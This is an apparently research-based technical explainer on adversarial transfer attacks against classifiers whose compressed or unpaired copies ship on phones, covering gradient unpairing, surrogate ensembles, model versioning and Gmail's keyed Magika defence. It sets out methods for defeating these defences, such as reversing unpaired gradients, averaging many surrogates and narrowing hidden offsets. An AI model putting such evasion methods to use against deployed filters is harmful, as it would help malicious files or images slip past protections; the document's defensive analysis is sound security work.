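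An ordinary transfer test would miss the problem, because PGD on the phone model would push images in directions that make the server more confident of the correct answer. The RFR would be close to zero and the defence would look perfect, but the attacker would only have to run PGD in reverse, lowering the phone model's loss. A negative cosine wouldn't hinder a guided query attack either. The formula for P-RGF's best weight uses the cosine only in squared form, so a surrogate with a cosine of −0.3 is as useful as one with +0.3 once the attacker has reversed it.

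*TRS* identified the underlying flaw in 2021, in the related setting of ensembles. An earlier method had minimised the plain cosine between the members' gradients. *TRS* objected that the best possible score would make two models contradict each other, and penalised the absolute value instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \left|\frac{\nabla_x L_f \cdot \nabla_x L_g}{\|\nabla_x L_f\|_2\,\|\nabla_x L_g\|_2}\right|.$$

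This is smallest when the gradients are at right angles. The concern there was how the ensemble would function, but the same change also removes the problem of an attacker who reverses the gradient. Even so, Nasr and colleagues used the plain cosine when they applied unpairing to a file classifier in 2025.

The cross-entropy term limits how far training can reverse the shipped model's gradients. A linear classifier with a reversed gradient gives wrong answers, so training would not produce one. A neural network can classify an image correctly and still have a reversed gradient there, because its loss can curve. Full reversal on every image is unlikely, but a cosine similarity of −0.3 between the two models' gradients on many images would already be useful to an attacker.

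The absolute value constrains the angle only at the training images, so *TRS* added a term to control what happens nearby. The term searches around each image for the point with the largest gradients and reduces them, which makes the models smoother. With this term, a CIFAR-10 ensemble classified 50.5% of images correctly in the white-box PGD test that had completely defeated the ensemble trained on the cosine alone. Reducing the gradients only at the images themselves gave 15.7%.

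Unpairing is more constrained than ensemble training. *TRS* smooths every model it trains, but a provider using unpairing can smooth only the phone model and must leave the server model unchanged.

#### A gradient at right angles can still give something away

Even a cosine of zero doesn't guarantee that the phone model is useless to an attacker. In the earlier simplification, each model's gradient has a shared part and a part of its own, so we can write a gradient as three numbers: the shared part, the server's own part, and the phone model's own part.

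| Gradient | Shared | Server's own | Phone's own | Cosine with the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Unpaired phone model | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Shared part alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Twice the shared part, minus the phone model | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.82 |

The unpaired model keeps the shared part of the gradient, which helps it stay accurate, but offsets it by reversing the server's own part. An attacker can estimate the shared part by averaging the gradients of many models trained without the provider's help. Subtracting the phone model's gradient from this estimate recovers some of the server's own part and raises the cosine from 0.71 to 0.82.

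It is unknown whether real networks unpair in this way, but the example shows why a provider shouldn't rely only on the phone model's own cosine. If unpairing mostly reverses what is peculiar to the server, the shipped weights still contain that information with its sign reversed.

Nobody appears to have tested either form of reversal as an attack on an unpaired image classifier. The 2022 figures don't rule out that such an attack would work. Reversal would produce a low RFR, and the 15% fooling rate could mean either that the gradients were useless or that the attack didn't reverse them. A provider can check for simple reversal in minutes by plotting the signed cosines and running PGD in both directions.

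### What if the attacker retrains the phone model?

The provider controls the phone model only until it ships. After that, the attacker can train it further or use it to train something else.

Distillation looks promising for the attacker because the phone model still gives accurate answers. The attacker could run it on many unlabelled photographs and train a new network on its outputs. This training would not penalise similarity to the server model, so the new network might develop gradients like those of a model trained normally on that task. On CIFAR-10, an independently trained ResNet50 had a PGD RFR of 0.66, compared with 0.09 for the unpaired copy. An attacker who reached 0.66 would have undone most of the defence.

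The attacker could also fine-tune the phone model's own weights without the penalty. Those weights started out as the server's and may retain traces of them. It is hard to guess how far this would bring the gradients back towards the server's. Ordinary fine-tuning changed a close copy very little, so it might also change an unpaired model very little.

Research on other surrogates shows that retraining can make a model more useful for attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning a surrogate so that its features match those of a second "witness" model on both ordinary and adversarial images. Adversarial examples made on the tuned surrogate transferred markedly better, especially to networks with a different architecture, although large differences in architecture still limited transfer. An attacker could use any public classifier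 as the witness. The tuning requires some computation once and doesn't slow later attacks.

Queries to the server offer a more direct route. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, retrained the surrogate during the attack. Whenever the attack changes an image by a small amount $\Delta$, the server's scores show how much the logarithm of the correct label's probability $P$ has changed. The surrogate's gradient $\nabla_g$ for the same quantity ought to predict that change:

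$$\nabla_g \cdot \Delta \approx \gamma\,\big(\log P_{\text{after}} - \log P_{\text{before}}\big),$$

where $\gamma$ corrects for a difference in scale. The attack collects 24 such measurements at a time and adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the errors. This is nearly unpairing in reverse, with the server's answers standing in for the gradient that the attacker can't see.

With a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the average number of queries in a successful attack on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, fell from 295.7 to 243.8. Most of the gain came from matching the changes. When Yang and colleagues matched only the server's scores, the average was 276.8. After learning on one set of 1,000 photographs, the surrogate also cut the average on a new set from 183.0 queries to 151.3 without further training.

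Those savings are modest, and they came from starting with surrogates that already worked. A VGG-16 surrogate gained nothing on average. An unpaired model would have more to relearn, and each query gives the slope along only one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. The method also needs scores, so this version doesn't work against a server that returns only labels.

The attacker's success may depend largely on how much data they have. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when attackers steal a server's model and the owner replaces it with a new version. The attackers had 10% of the original training data and tried to build better surrogates from the stolen model. Training a new network on the stolen model's outputs failed on ImageNet and on a skin-cancer task, where fewer than 2% of attacks transferred. The attacks had to produce a chosen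 wrong label, which is harder than producing any error, but the failure suggests that distillation does not reliably produce an effective surrogate.

Shan and colleagues also let attackers delete some of the stolen weights at random and retrain the rest. Deleting up to about 30% helped the attackers somewhat, but beyond that the surrogate became too different from the target to be useful. The defence was a filter that recognises examples made on stolen versions, so attackers had to evade the filter as well as fool the model. The results are therefore only a rough guide to retraining an unpaired model.

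Only Nasr and colleagues have directly tested retraining as an attack on unpairing. Their attacks on a file classifier grew stronger as they fine-tuned more variants of the released model with the same unpairing loss. For image classifiers, distilling an unpaired model or fine-tuning it without the unpairing penalty seems untested.

### Repeated updates

Providers update their models, and attackers can keep every version they have received. Hong and colleagues left open what happens when someone combines them.

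Suppose the server stays the same and the provider ships $k$ phone models, each with a small remaining cosine $\rho$ with the server's gradient. If the rest of each gradient points in an unrelated direction, averaging the gradients gives a cosine of

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho^2}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, averaging four versions gives a cosine of about 0.20, ten give 0.30, and 25 give 0.45. Ten models that each look safe could together reach the range where attacks on CIFAR-10 began to work well. If every cosine were zero, an attacker would gain nothing by averaging. The attacker also gains less when the versions resemble each other, so a provider that makes only small changes between releases exposes less with each one.

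Updating the server creates a different problem, because unpairing trains the phone model to differ from one particular server. The phone model in the table above has a gradient at right angles to its server's. If the provider trained a new server from scratch, with the same shared part and a new part of its own, the cosine between the old phone model's gradient and the new server's would be 0.41. The provider can't recall the old phone model, so it would have to choose the new server taking every earlier phone model into account.

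Experiments with stolen server models suggest that attackers can make much stronger attacks by combining several versions of a model. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) trained 50 versions of a classifier, adding different synthetic images to each version's training data to change what it learned. They then selected eight in sequence, each time picking the version that best resisted an attack made on all those already selected. On CIFAR-10, attacks made on a single version fooled another 19% of the time on average, while attacks made on the first seven together fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time.

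Those versions were designed to resist this kind of attack, and Ding and colleagues counted only images that had already fooled at least one earlier version. Unpaired phone models might do better or worse, but the jump from 19% to 75.2% shows that testing releases one at a time can miss most of the danger.

Models trained to have dissimilar gradients have done badly in a similar test. Shan and colleagues trained sets of models with the *TRS* method and deployed them one after another, replacing each when an attacker stole it. They counted how many thefts the service could survive before attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time. Against PGD attacks, the average was 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet, so one stolen model was often enough to push the success rate above 20%. The TRS models were also less accurate, at 84% on CIFAR-10 compared with 92.1% for an ordinary model.

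That is discouraging for unpairing, though *TRS* has to keep several models dissimilar from one another at once, while unpairing only has to make each phone model differ from the server model. The two tasks are most alike when the provider also keeps replacing the server model.

If a provider has already shipped a plain quantised copy, unpairing the next release does not stop attackers from using the old one for as long as the server model stays the same. Lightly updating the server model may not help much either, because ordinary fine-tuning does little to stop PGD examples from transferring.

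## A production test: Gmail's file-type classifier

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the best test so far of defences that make a private model differ from a public one. They attacked the file classifier inside Gmail, then tried six ways of protecting it. For each, they considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the provider's defence and designs the attack around it. The study partly answers a question Hong and colleagues had left open, whether stronger attacks would weaken similarity unpairing.

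### An identical model, not a compressed one

The public model, Magika, was an uncompressed open release identical to Gmail's classifier. A plain 8-bit copy is almost as useful to an attacker, so the attacker's starting point here resembles the worst case for on-device models.

Google's Magika is a few megabytes in size and takes about five milliseconds per file on one processor, according to its project page. The version in the study reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file and gives a probability for each file type. Google runs Magika on hundreds of billions of files a week across Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing. Its developers never presented it as resistant to attack, and wrote that they looked forward to seeing adversarial examples.

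Changing 13 bytes made the public model, Magika, misidentify the file type in 90% of cases across seven common formats, without breaking the files. Nasr and colleagues tested the whole Gmail pipeline only as a proof of concept, so nobody outside Google knows what share of such files Gmail would have delivered.

A limit on the number of changed bytes constrains an attacker less than the per-pixel cap on images does. An altered photograph still has to look right to a person, but a malicious file only has to run, and 100 changed bytes are no more obvious than ten. Nasr and colleagues used the count to compare defences, and acknowledged that a motivated attacker could change more bytes.

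Attackers could already download the weights, so most of the defences in the Gmail study change the private model, which Hong and colleagues treat as fixed in their games. Retraining a network of a few megabytes takes little compute, but a company with a very large server model may not be able to retrain it.

### How an attacker uses many surrogates

The attacker in the study knows Magika's published design, has its training code and can collect similar files, but doesn't have Google's own training set. With those resources the attacker can train many surrogates and look for one altered file $x'$ that fools all of them, by raising their average loss:

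$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_i(x'),\,y\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of surrogates, $f_i$ is one of them and $y$ is the true file type.

Averaging helps because it cancels the quirks of individual models. Suppose the gradients of any two separately trained models, including the private one, have a cosine of $\rho$. The average gradient of $N$ surrogates then has a cosine with the private model's gradient of

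$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{1+(N-1)\rho}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, the formula gives 0.44 for four surrogates and 0.51 for 16. Adding more can't raise the value above 0.55, because the surrogates carry no information about what is unique to the private model. Against an undefended classifier, 0.5 may still be plenty. The formula is only a rough guide for files, where an attacker has to replace whole bytes and can't make smaller changes.

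Experiments on images show a similar pattern of steady but slowing gains. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, combined up to 64 public classifiers to attack others they had left out, within the usual cap of 8/255. Their attacks had to produce a chosen wrong label. The success rate followed

$$\text{success} = \alpha \log T + C,$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target and the setting. Each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, so going from one surrogate to two helps as much as going from 32 to 64. The rule also held for six defended classifiers. But simple averaging stopped working on images as the number grew, because the surrogates' gradients conflicted and cancelled out almost entirely. Liu and colleagues had to use an attack that favours directions on which the surrogates agree.

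### Retraining, redesigning and hiding the input

The simplest defence is to retrain the private model from a different random start. This cut the success rate of a ten-byte attack from 90% to 35% when the attacker had one surrogate. But as the attacker trained more surrogates, the success rate rose back towards that of a direct attack, and even one extra surrogate made a noticeable difference.

A single surrogate became even less useful when the provider gave the private model a different architecture. The attacker therefore trained surrogates with varied designs, using one to four convolutional layers, filters between 8 and 16 wide, and one to four fully connected layers. Each had to reach at least 95% accuracy. Attacks transferred better as the attacker added surrogates, though Nasr and colleagues noted that this couldn't guarantee evasion against a provider with a lot of computing power.

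This result matters for compact phone models, which looked fairly safe in 2022 partly because their designs differ from the server's. Hong and colleagues attacked with one surrogate at a time. An attacker who combined a company's MobileNetV2 with several networks of other designs would probably exceed the RFR of 0.35 that MobileNetV2 reached alone on ImageNet.

The researchers also tried hiding the preprocessing. The private model still took 1,536 bytes from each file, but at slightly different offsets that Google would keep secret. Surrogates built with the wrong offsets take in partly different bytes, so some of the changes that fool them may never reach the private model. Hiding the offsets lowered transfer considerably for one surrogate.

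The attacker responded by training up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen offsets, which raised the success rate above 90%. A more careful attacker first sent test files to the private model, used its outputs to narrow down the offsets, and trained surrogates to match. This took less computing, though still more than attacking a model with no hidden offsets.

The offsets make a poor secret because there are too few possible combinations. If each of the three segments can move by up to 300 bytes in either direction, there are $601^3$ combinations, or about 217 million. Most of those are near-duplicates, since a 512-byte segment moved by ten bytes still covers 98% of the same bytes. A surrogate can therefore be useful without the exact offsets.

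These three defences barely change accuracy on ordinary files. They may also protect large models better than they protected Magika, because a determined attacker can train 4,096 copies of a very small network, but training 4,096 large image classifiers would take an enormous amount of compute. For common image tasks, however, attackers can download surrogates instead of training them, as Liu and colleagues did.

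### Adversarial training and unpairing

For adversarial training, Nasr and colleagues used the public model to make adversarial files during training and taught the private model to classify them correctly alongside ordinary ones. They trained separate versions on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes. Each version resisted attacks up to about the size it had trained on, but larger attacks began to succeed nearly every time.

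Adversarial training reduced the private model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% with ten-byte training and to under 90% with 15-byte training. If the same rates applied to Google's traffic, even the two-point drop would mean two billion extra errors for every hundred billion files. An attacker can also give surrogates the same training, so Nasr and colleagues didn't pursue this defence further.

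Similarity unpairing changes the public model instead. Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned that model for ten passes through the data. Accuracy barely changed, and an attacker with access only to the public model did worse than before.

The adaptive attacker then fine-tuned more versions of the released model with the same unpairing loss and attacked them all together. With more versions, the attacker could change far fewer bytes and still reach 90% success. The attacker weakened unpairing with an existing technique, as researchers had been combining surrogates to improve transfer since 2016.

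A plausible explanation is that each version differs from the released model in its own way but has to stay accurate. Averaging the versions would cancel their individual differences and keep the evidence that any accurate classifier relies on, including the private one. If so, the attacker works around the unpairing without reversing it.

This is weaker evidence against unpairing than it appears, because an attacker with this much data and computing power could train surrogates from scratch without the released weights. In the random-seed test, surrogates trained this way also did nearly as well as a direct attack. Unpairing may therefore have removed most of the harm of publishing the weights while still leaving Gmail too easy to fool for Google's purposes.

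### One round of AES

The defence that Google deployed in Gmail scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the private classifier processes them. It borrows from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that the US standards agency NIST adopted for protecting electronic data. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) specifies blocks of 16 bytes, keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and 10 to 14 rounds of scrambling depending on the key. The cipher arranges each block as a four-by-four grid. A normal round has four steps:

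1. Replace every byte using a fixed substitution table.
2. Shift three of the grid's rows sideways by different amounts.
3. Mix the four bytes in each column together.
4. Combine the result with bytes derived from the key.

Nasr and colleagues split Magika's 1,536-byte input into 96 blocks, applied one round of encryption to each, and trained the private classifier on the result. One round is far too weak to keep a message secret, but the attacker here never sees the encrypted bytes.

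To train a matching surrogate, an attacker now has to match the key as well. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, compared with 217 million in the example with offsets. A nearly correct key is also much less useful, because one wrong byte changes part of every block. The attacker can therefore train surrogates that cover only a tiny fraction of the possible keys.

More rounds would hide more, but they also destroy the patterns that the classifier needs. Many file types contain recurring markers, such as the characters at the start of a PDF. After one round, each scrambled byte depends on only four of the 16 original bytes in its block. If those four recur from file to file, so does the scrambled byte, and the classifier can learn it. After two rounds, every scrambled byte depends on all 16, so a change anywhere in the block alters the whole pattern. (This assumes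 that the single round includes the column mixing, which the standard omits from a cipher's last round.)

In the experiments, accuracy fell significantly as the number of rounds increased. It also fell when the researchers tried a mode of AES that chains the blocks, making each depend on those before it. They therefore scrambled every block independently.

To test the defence, they trained 512 surrogates with different keys and random starts, then searched for files that fooled all of them. Even this well-funded attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed only 20% of the time. The 20% figure may overstate how well the attack transferred, because changing many bytes at random also causes some errors. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

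Google was able to keep the public model available. In November 2025, *Announcing Magika 1.0* introduced a version that recognises more than 200 file types, and reported over a million downloads a month. Gmail's private version no longer matches the public one.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the defence would not stop someone who obtained the key and the private weights from attacking the model directly. Searching for attacks by querying the private model also worked better than transfer. They claim only that holding the public model no longer gives an attacker an advantage.

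### Secret keys that failed

Earlier work on images had shown that a huge number of possible keys doesn't guarantee security. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposed dividing an image into small blocks and transforming the pixels in each with a secret key, in one version by shuffling them. A classifier trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 images was 97% accurate and appeared to resist attack.

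*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) broke the shuffling defense without finding its secret key. The attacker had the classifier's weights and trained a substitute for the shuffling step until the classifier gave the right answers. The attacker then used gradients computed through this substitute to reduce the classifier's accuracy to zero. Gmail keeps both its weights and its key secret, so this attack doesn't apply directly. But if the weights leaked, Google couldn't assume that the key alone would protect the classifier.

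An attacker sometimes doesn't need the weights. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) reported that an earlier keyed classifier for ImageNet got only 10% of images right when attacked using a surrogate trained with a guessed key. The guessed key was evidently close enough for the attack to work, whereas 512 wrong keys were not in the Gmail test. This suggests that AES scrambling varies more from key to key in ways that affect the classifier.

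The choice of surrogates could still have made Gmail's defence look stronger than it is. Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defence, which re-encodes each CIFAR-10 image using a small neural network whose random initialisation serves as the key. Without an attack, the classifier was 93.1% accurate. The table shows its accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks from each source, with perturbations capped at 8/255.

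| Surrogates | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| One ordinary model, no key | 81.9 |
| Ten models with the attacker's own keys | 75.6 |
| One adversarially trained model, no key | 39.2 |
| All 23 surrogates tried | 37.0 |

Attacks built on ten copies of the defence, each with a different key, achieved little. Attacks built on a single adversarially trained model with no key were far more successful, perhaps because they rely less on small quirks that scrambling can remove. In the Gmail test, all 512 surrogates copied the defence. Attacks built on an adversarially trained surrogate that takes unscrambled files might succeed more than 20% of the time, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that attacks from unrelated models might still transfer.

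Keys can also make networks differ from one another. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used them to block the transfer of adversarial examples between networks on small devices, and could typically trace a detected example to the device on which an attacker had developed it.

### Images and compressed models

Nasr and colleagues doubted that their defence would suit harder tasks. They thought it worked for Magika because file types differ so much that the classifier can lose some information and still classify them accurately. Where the patterns are subtler, scrambling might reduce accuracy too much.

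Photographs are probably one such case. In a photograph, the bytes 120 and 121 are almost the same shade, and a classifier benefits from treating them alike. The AES substitution table does not preserve that closeness, so two nearly identical pictures can look quite different after substitution. In a file header, the same bytes can stand for two unrelated symbols, so replacing them with two other unrelated values does little harm.

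Even gentler scrambling can lower accuracy. When MaungMaung and colleagues only shuffled the pixel values within 7-by-7-pixel blocks, their ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. They retrained just its first and last layers, for one pass through the data, so fuller training might recover some of the loss. The classifier kept about 65% accuracy under attacks made on the original, undefended model. Those attacks used a standard suite called AutoAttack, with a cap of 4/255, half the usual one. The 65% may be optimistic, because AutoAttack transferred worse from an ordinary model than plain PGD did in Rusu and colleagues' tests.

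A secret key also makes it harder to put a compressed copy of the server model on a phone. If the server model needs scrambled images, a quantised or pruned copy will need them too, and the phone can't run the copy without the key. Once the key is on the phone, the owner can try to extract it along with the weights. To keep the key off phones, the provider would have to train a separate phone model on ordinary images, which takes more work than quantising or pruning the server model.

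Distillation would still be possible, because the server can scramble each image privately and pass only its answers to the student. The student would learn to imitate the keyed model without needing the key. The Gmail study included no compressed or distilled models, so it remains unclear whether the student's gradients would help an attacker.

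## Robust training, hardened servers and varied copies

Keyed inputs like Gmail's would probably cost an image filter too much accuracy, so its provider needs another way to protect the server. The best-studied one is adversarial training, which solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

For each training image $x$, a few steps of PGD search for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model classifies the altered image correctly. A provider can train the server model, the phone model or both this way, but training both turns out to be a mistake.

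### Hardening the server

Hong and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 ResNet50 this way, with seven PGD steps per image and a cap of 8/255. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.0% to 80.2%. They then made on-device models for the hardened server and attacked it as before.

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained? | Its accuracy (%) | RFR of PGD | Fooling rate of query attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
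| None | – | – | – | 23 |
| Attacker's own ResNet50 | yes | 80.2 | 0.65 | 49 |
| Quantised copy | yes, like the server | 80.2 | 1.00 | 64 |
| Pruned copy | yes, like the server | 76.8 | 0.80 | 53 |
| MobileNetV2 | yes | 80.8 | 0.61 | 47 |
| SqueezeNet | yes | 78.2 | 0.62 | 48 |
| NASNet | yes | 75.2 | 0.52 | 43 |
| Distilled ResNet18 | no | 87.7 | 0.05 | 25 |
| Distilled NASNet | no | 81.0 | 0.10 | 26 |

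With an RFR of 1.00, the quantised copy is still a perfect surrogate, but attacks that use it do less damage to a hardened server. The query attack using the copy failed on 36% of images against the hardened server, but never failed against the undefended one.

The average number of queries with the quantised copy rose from 14 to 1,475. If failed attacks again count as 4,000 queries each, they account for nearly all of the increase, and successful attacks took only about 55 each.

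On the hardened server, an attacker with the quantised copy had a fooling rate 41 points higher than an attacker with only queries. On the undefended server, the difference was 72 points. Compared with an attacker who had trained their own ResNet50, the copy raised the fooling rate by 15 points on the hardened server and 18 on the undefended one. Hardening therefore made the server harder to fool but hardly changed how much the release helps an attacker who already has their own model.

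Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes by the server. Hong and colleagues picked their 1,000 test images at random, and a server with 80.2% accuracy gets about a fifth of them wrong before anyone alters them. If those images counted as successes, ordinary mistakes would account for most of the 23% in the first row, but the differences between rows would stay the same.

Hong and colleagues also adversarially trained RobNet, a network design that an automated search had found to resist attack, and used it as the server model. It reached 77% accuracy but did no better against the attack, as its 8-bit copy again had an RFR of 1.00.

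The two distilled students barely helped the attacker. They learned from the hardened server's outputs but apparently trained only on unaltered images, so they didn't share its robustness. A provider could ship such a student quite safely. Oddly, the ResNet18 student is more accurate than the larger server model it was distilled from, so the provider would be running the server model only for its resistance to attack.

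### Hardening the phone model

The provider can instead leave the server model unchanged and adversarially train the phone model it ships. The next table compares ordinary and adversarially trained phone models as surrogates for the undefended CIFAR-10 server model.

| Phone model | Accuracy (%), ordinary → robust | RFR of PGD | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 91 → 83 | 0.66 → 0.27 | 82 → 47 |
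| ResNet18 | 88 → 78 | 0.70 → 0.30 | 85 → 47 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92 → 82 | 0.72 → 0.22 | 87 → 44 |
| SqueezeNet | 89 → 81 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 67 → 47 |
| NASNet | 85 → 75 | 0.46 → 0.42 | 67 → 59 |

Most of the robust models were much worse surrogates, though all of them still helped the attacker more than queries alone, which fooled the server on 28% of images. The NASNet hardly improved.

Hong and colleagues report that robust training lowers accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points. That range is consistent with comparing the robust networks to their unpaired ResNet50, which scored 93%. The robust networks scored about 8 to 10 points lower than ordinary networks of the same design. Either loss is large, given that unpairing a ResNet50 gave more protection on this benchmark without reducing accuracy.

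Robust distillation reduced accuracy even more. This method trains the student to give the same answers to adversarially altered images as the teacher gives to the unaltered ones. A ResNet18 trained this way had an RFR of 0.26 under PGD and a fooling rate of 44%, about the same as the adversarially trained ResNet18 in the table, but its accuracy was only 72%.

An attacker can also undo much of the protection by retraining the phone model. Fenaux and colleagues tested an attack called LGV, which trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before using it. Against undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, a standard attack cut accuracy by 14 points when built with their most robust surrogate and by 91 points when built with undefended ones. LGV cut accuracy by 89.5 points with the same robust surrogate and by 92.5 points with undefended ones. The researchers suggested that the extra training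 removes the surrogate's robustness.

LGV needs training data, and an attacker with suitable data could train a surrogate without the phone model. So a robust phone model mainly hinders attackers with little data of their own.

### Are robust models better or worse surrogates?

A December 2025 study, *Defense That Attacks*, seems to contradict these results. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa adversarially trained 36 image networks and compared them with ordinary versions of the same designs. The transfer test used four small networks as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in both versions. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered ImageNet photographs, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

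| Surrogate | Ordinary targets (%) | Adversarially trained targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates did more damage to both defended and ordinary targets. In their ImageNet tests, Fenaux and colleagues also found these surrogates more damaging to defended targets. But the two studies disagree about ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues found the surrogates about six points more damaging, while Fenaux and colleagues found them 25 points less damaging on average.

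The size of the permitted change is probably a large part of the explanation. Awad and colleagues allowed 16/255, while Fenaux and colleagues allowed 4/255 on ImageNet and Hong and colleagues allowed 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Awad and colleagues argue that robust models rely on the main parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary models rely on textures. An attack on those parts probably needs larger changes, but it should then work on many models.

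Their surrogates were also only slightly robust, because the training allowed changes of at most 2/255. A direct PGD attack capped at 5/255 cut the accuracy of their adversarially trained DenseNet201 from 64.9% to 9.7%. Earlier research on surrogates had suggested that a little adversarial training helps an attacker more than a lot does.

Awad and colleagues also used a different attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), which was designed to transfer between very different architectures. It adds up gradients at 20 brightness levels between a black image and the photograph, and carries part of each step's direction into the next. Rerunning the experiment at 4/255 with both MIG and PGD would show how much each factor matters.

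The averages also obscure the results for the pairs that most resemble a phone model and its server. In three of these pairs, the small and large networks come from the same family. The table again gives the large network's accuracy under attack.

| Small → large network | Ordinary large, ordinary small (%) | Ordinary large, robust small (%) | Robust large, ordinary small (%) | Robust large, robust small (%) |
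|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 → DenseNet201 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 46.6 | 6.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 → B7 | 14.4 | 22.9 | 43.1 | 6.4 |
| ViT-Tiny → ViT-Base | 33.9 | 39.5 | 48.3 | 6.9 |

A robust small network is a slightly worse surrogate for an ordinary large network, as Hong and colleagues' tests showed, but a dangerously good one for a robust large network. A provider that hardens its server model should therefore ship an ordinary phone model. Quantising or pruning the hardened model produces a robust phone model instead, because the copy inherits the server model's robustness along with its weights.

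### Does it help to keep the defence secret?

If attacks work best when the surrogate matches the target, a provider gains something by not revealing whether it has hardened its server. Fenaux and colleagues estimated how much by treating the choice as a game. The provider picks a defended or undefended model, and the attacker picks a defended or undefended surrogate. For one attack on ImageNet, VNI-FGSM, the target's error rates were:

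| | Undefended target (%) | Defended target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A provider that has to announce its choice should defend the model, and the attacker then uses a defended surrogate and causes an error rate of 36.41%. If the provider can keep its choice secret, it does best by choosing at random, with a 21.53% chance of using an undefended model. This holds the error rate to 36.07% whatever the attacker does.

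In this example, the defender gains 0.34 points from secrecy. Across nine attacks and two datasets, secrecy made no difference in seven of the eighteen cases and helped by 0.02 to 1.04 points in the other eleven. When the attacker could also choose the attack, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

Even these small gains depend on the attacker having only one attempt. An attacker who can upload two images can try one from each kind of surrogate. A provider that ships a quantised copy of its server also cannot hide how robust the server is, because anyone can run PGD on the copy and see how well it resists.

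### Training the server against known surrogates

Adversarial training lowers accuracy so much partly because it prepares the model for an attacker who has its weights. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang et al., 2023) prepares a server for a weaker attacker, who downloads public models and hopes that attacks made on them will transfer to the server. This attacker can't train a model or send many queries.

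PubDef makes its training examples on other people's models, which stay fixed while the server model trains, so the provider can make the examples once, in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimated that, for 50 passes through the data, PubDef takes about half as long as ordinary adversarial training.

The choice of public models matters more than their number. For CIFAR-10 the best recipe used four:

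- an ordinary model
- one trained to resist changes with a per-pixel cap
- one trained to resist changes with a straight-line cap
- one trained to cope with corruptions such as blur and noise

Leaving out either of the last two lowered accuracy under attack by about 30 points. Using all 24 available models instead of four raised it by only about one point.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested the result with 11 attacks built using each of 24 public models and reported the server's accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations.

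| Server | CIFAR-10, no attack (%) | CIFAR-10, attacked (%) | ImageNet, no attack (%) | ImageNet, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

The server trained only against PGD attacks made on three or four of the 24 models, but the protection mostly carried over to the rest. Accuracy was lower under the worst attack than under the attacks used in training, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points on ImageNet. Attacks made on four public models at once were no more effective than the best attack made on one.

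Hong and colleagues held the server's training fixed because they considered the drawbacks of hardening it too great. PubDef weakens that argument because it lowered accuracy by less than two points on ImageNet, although the drop was about five points on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes.

But PubDef gives no protection against someone with the server's own gradients, who can use PGD to reduce its accuracy to zero. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore recommended it only when the provider can keep the weights secret. A provider that quantises a PubDef server and ships the copy has given away a close approximation of those weights.

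PubDef may suit a provider that ships a separately trained phone model. The provider could train the server against attacks crafted on that model as well as on the four public ones. The same approach could help a provider that has already shipped a close copy of its old server and can't recall it, as long as the new server is trained from scratch. The similar defence tested for Gmail failed against attacks larger than those in its training. No published test of PubDef seems to have used a compressed phone model as a source.

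Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledged that a determined attacker could also evade PubDef by training a surrogate. The obvious choice would be another PubDef model, because the method and its source models are public and a surrogate usually works best when it matches the target.

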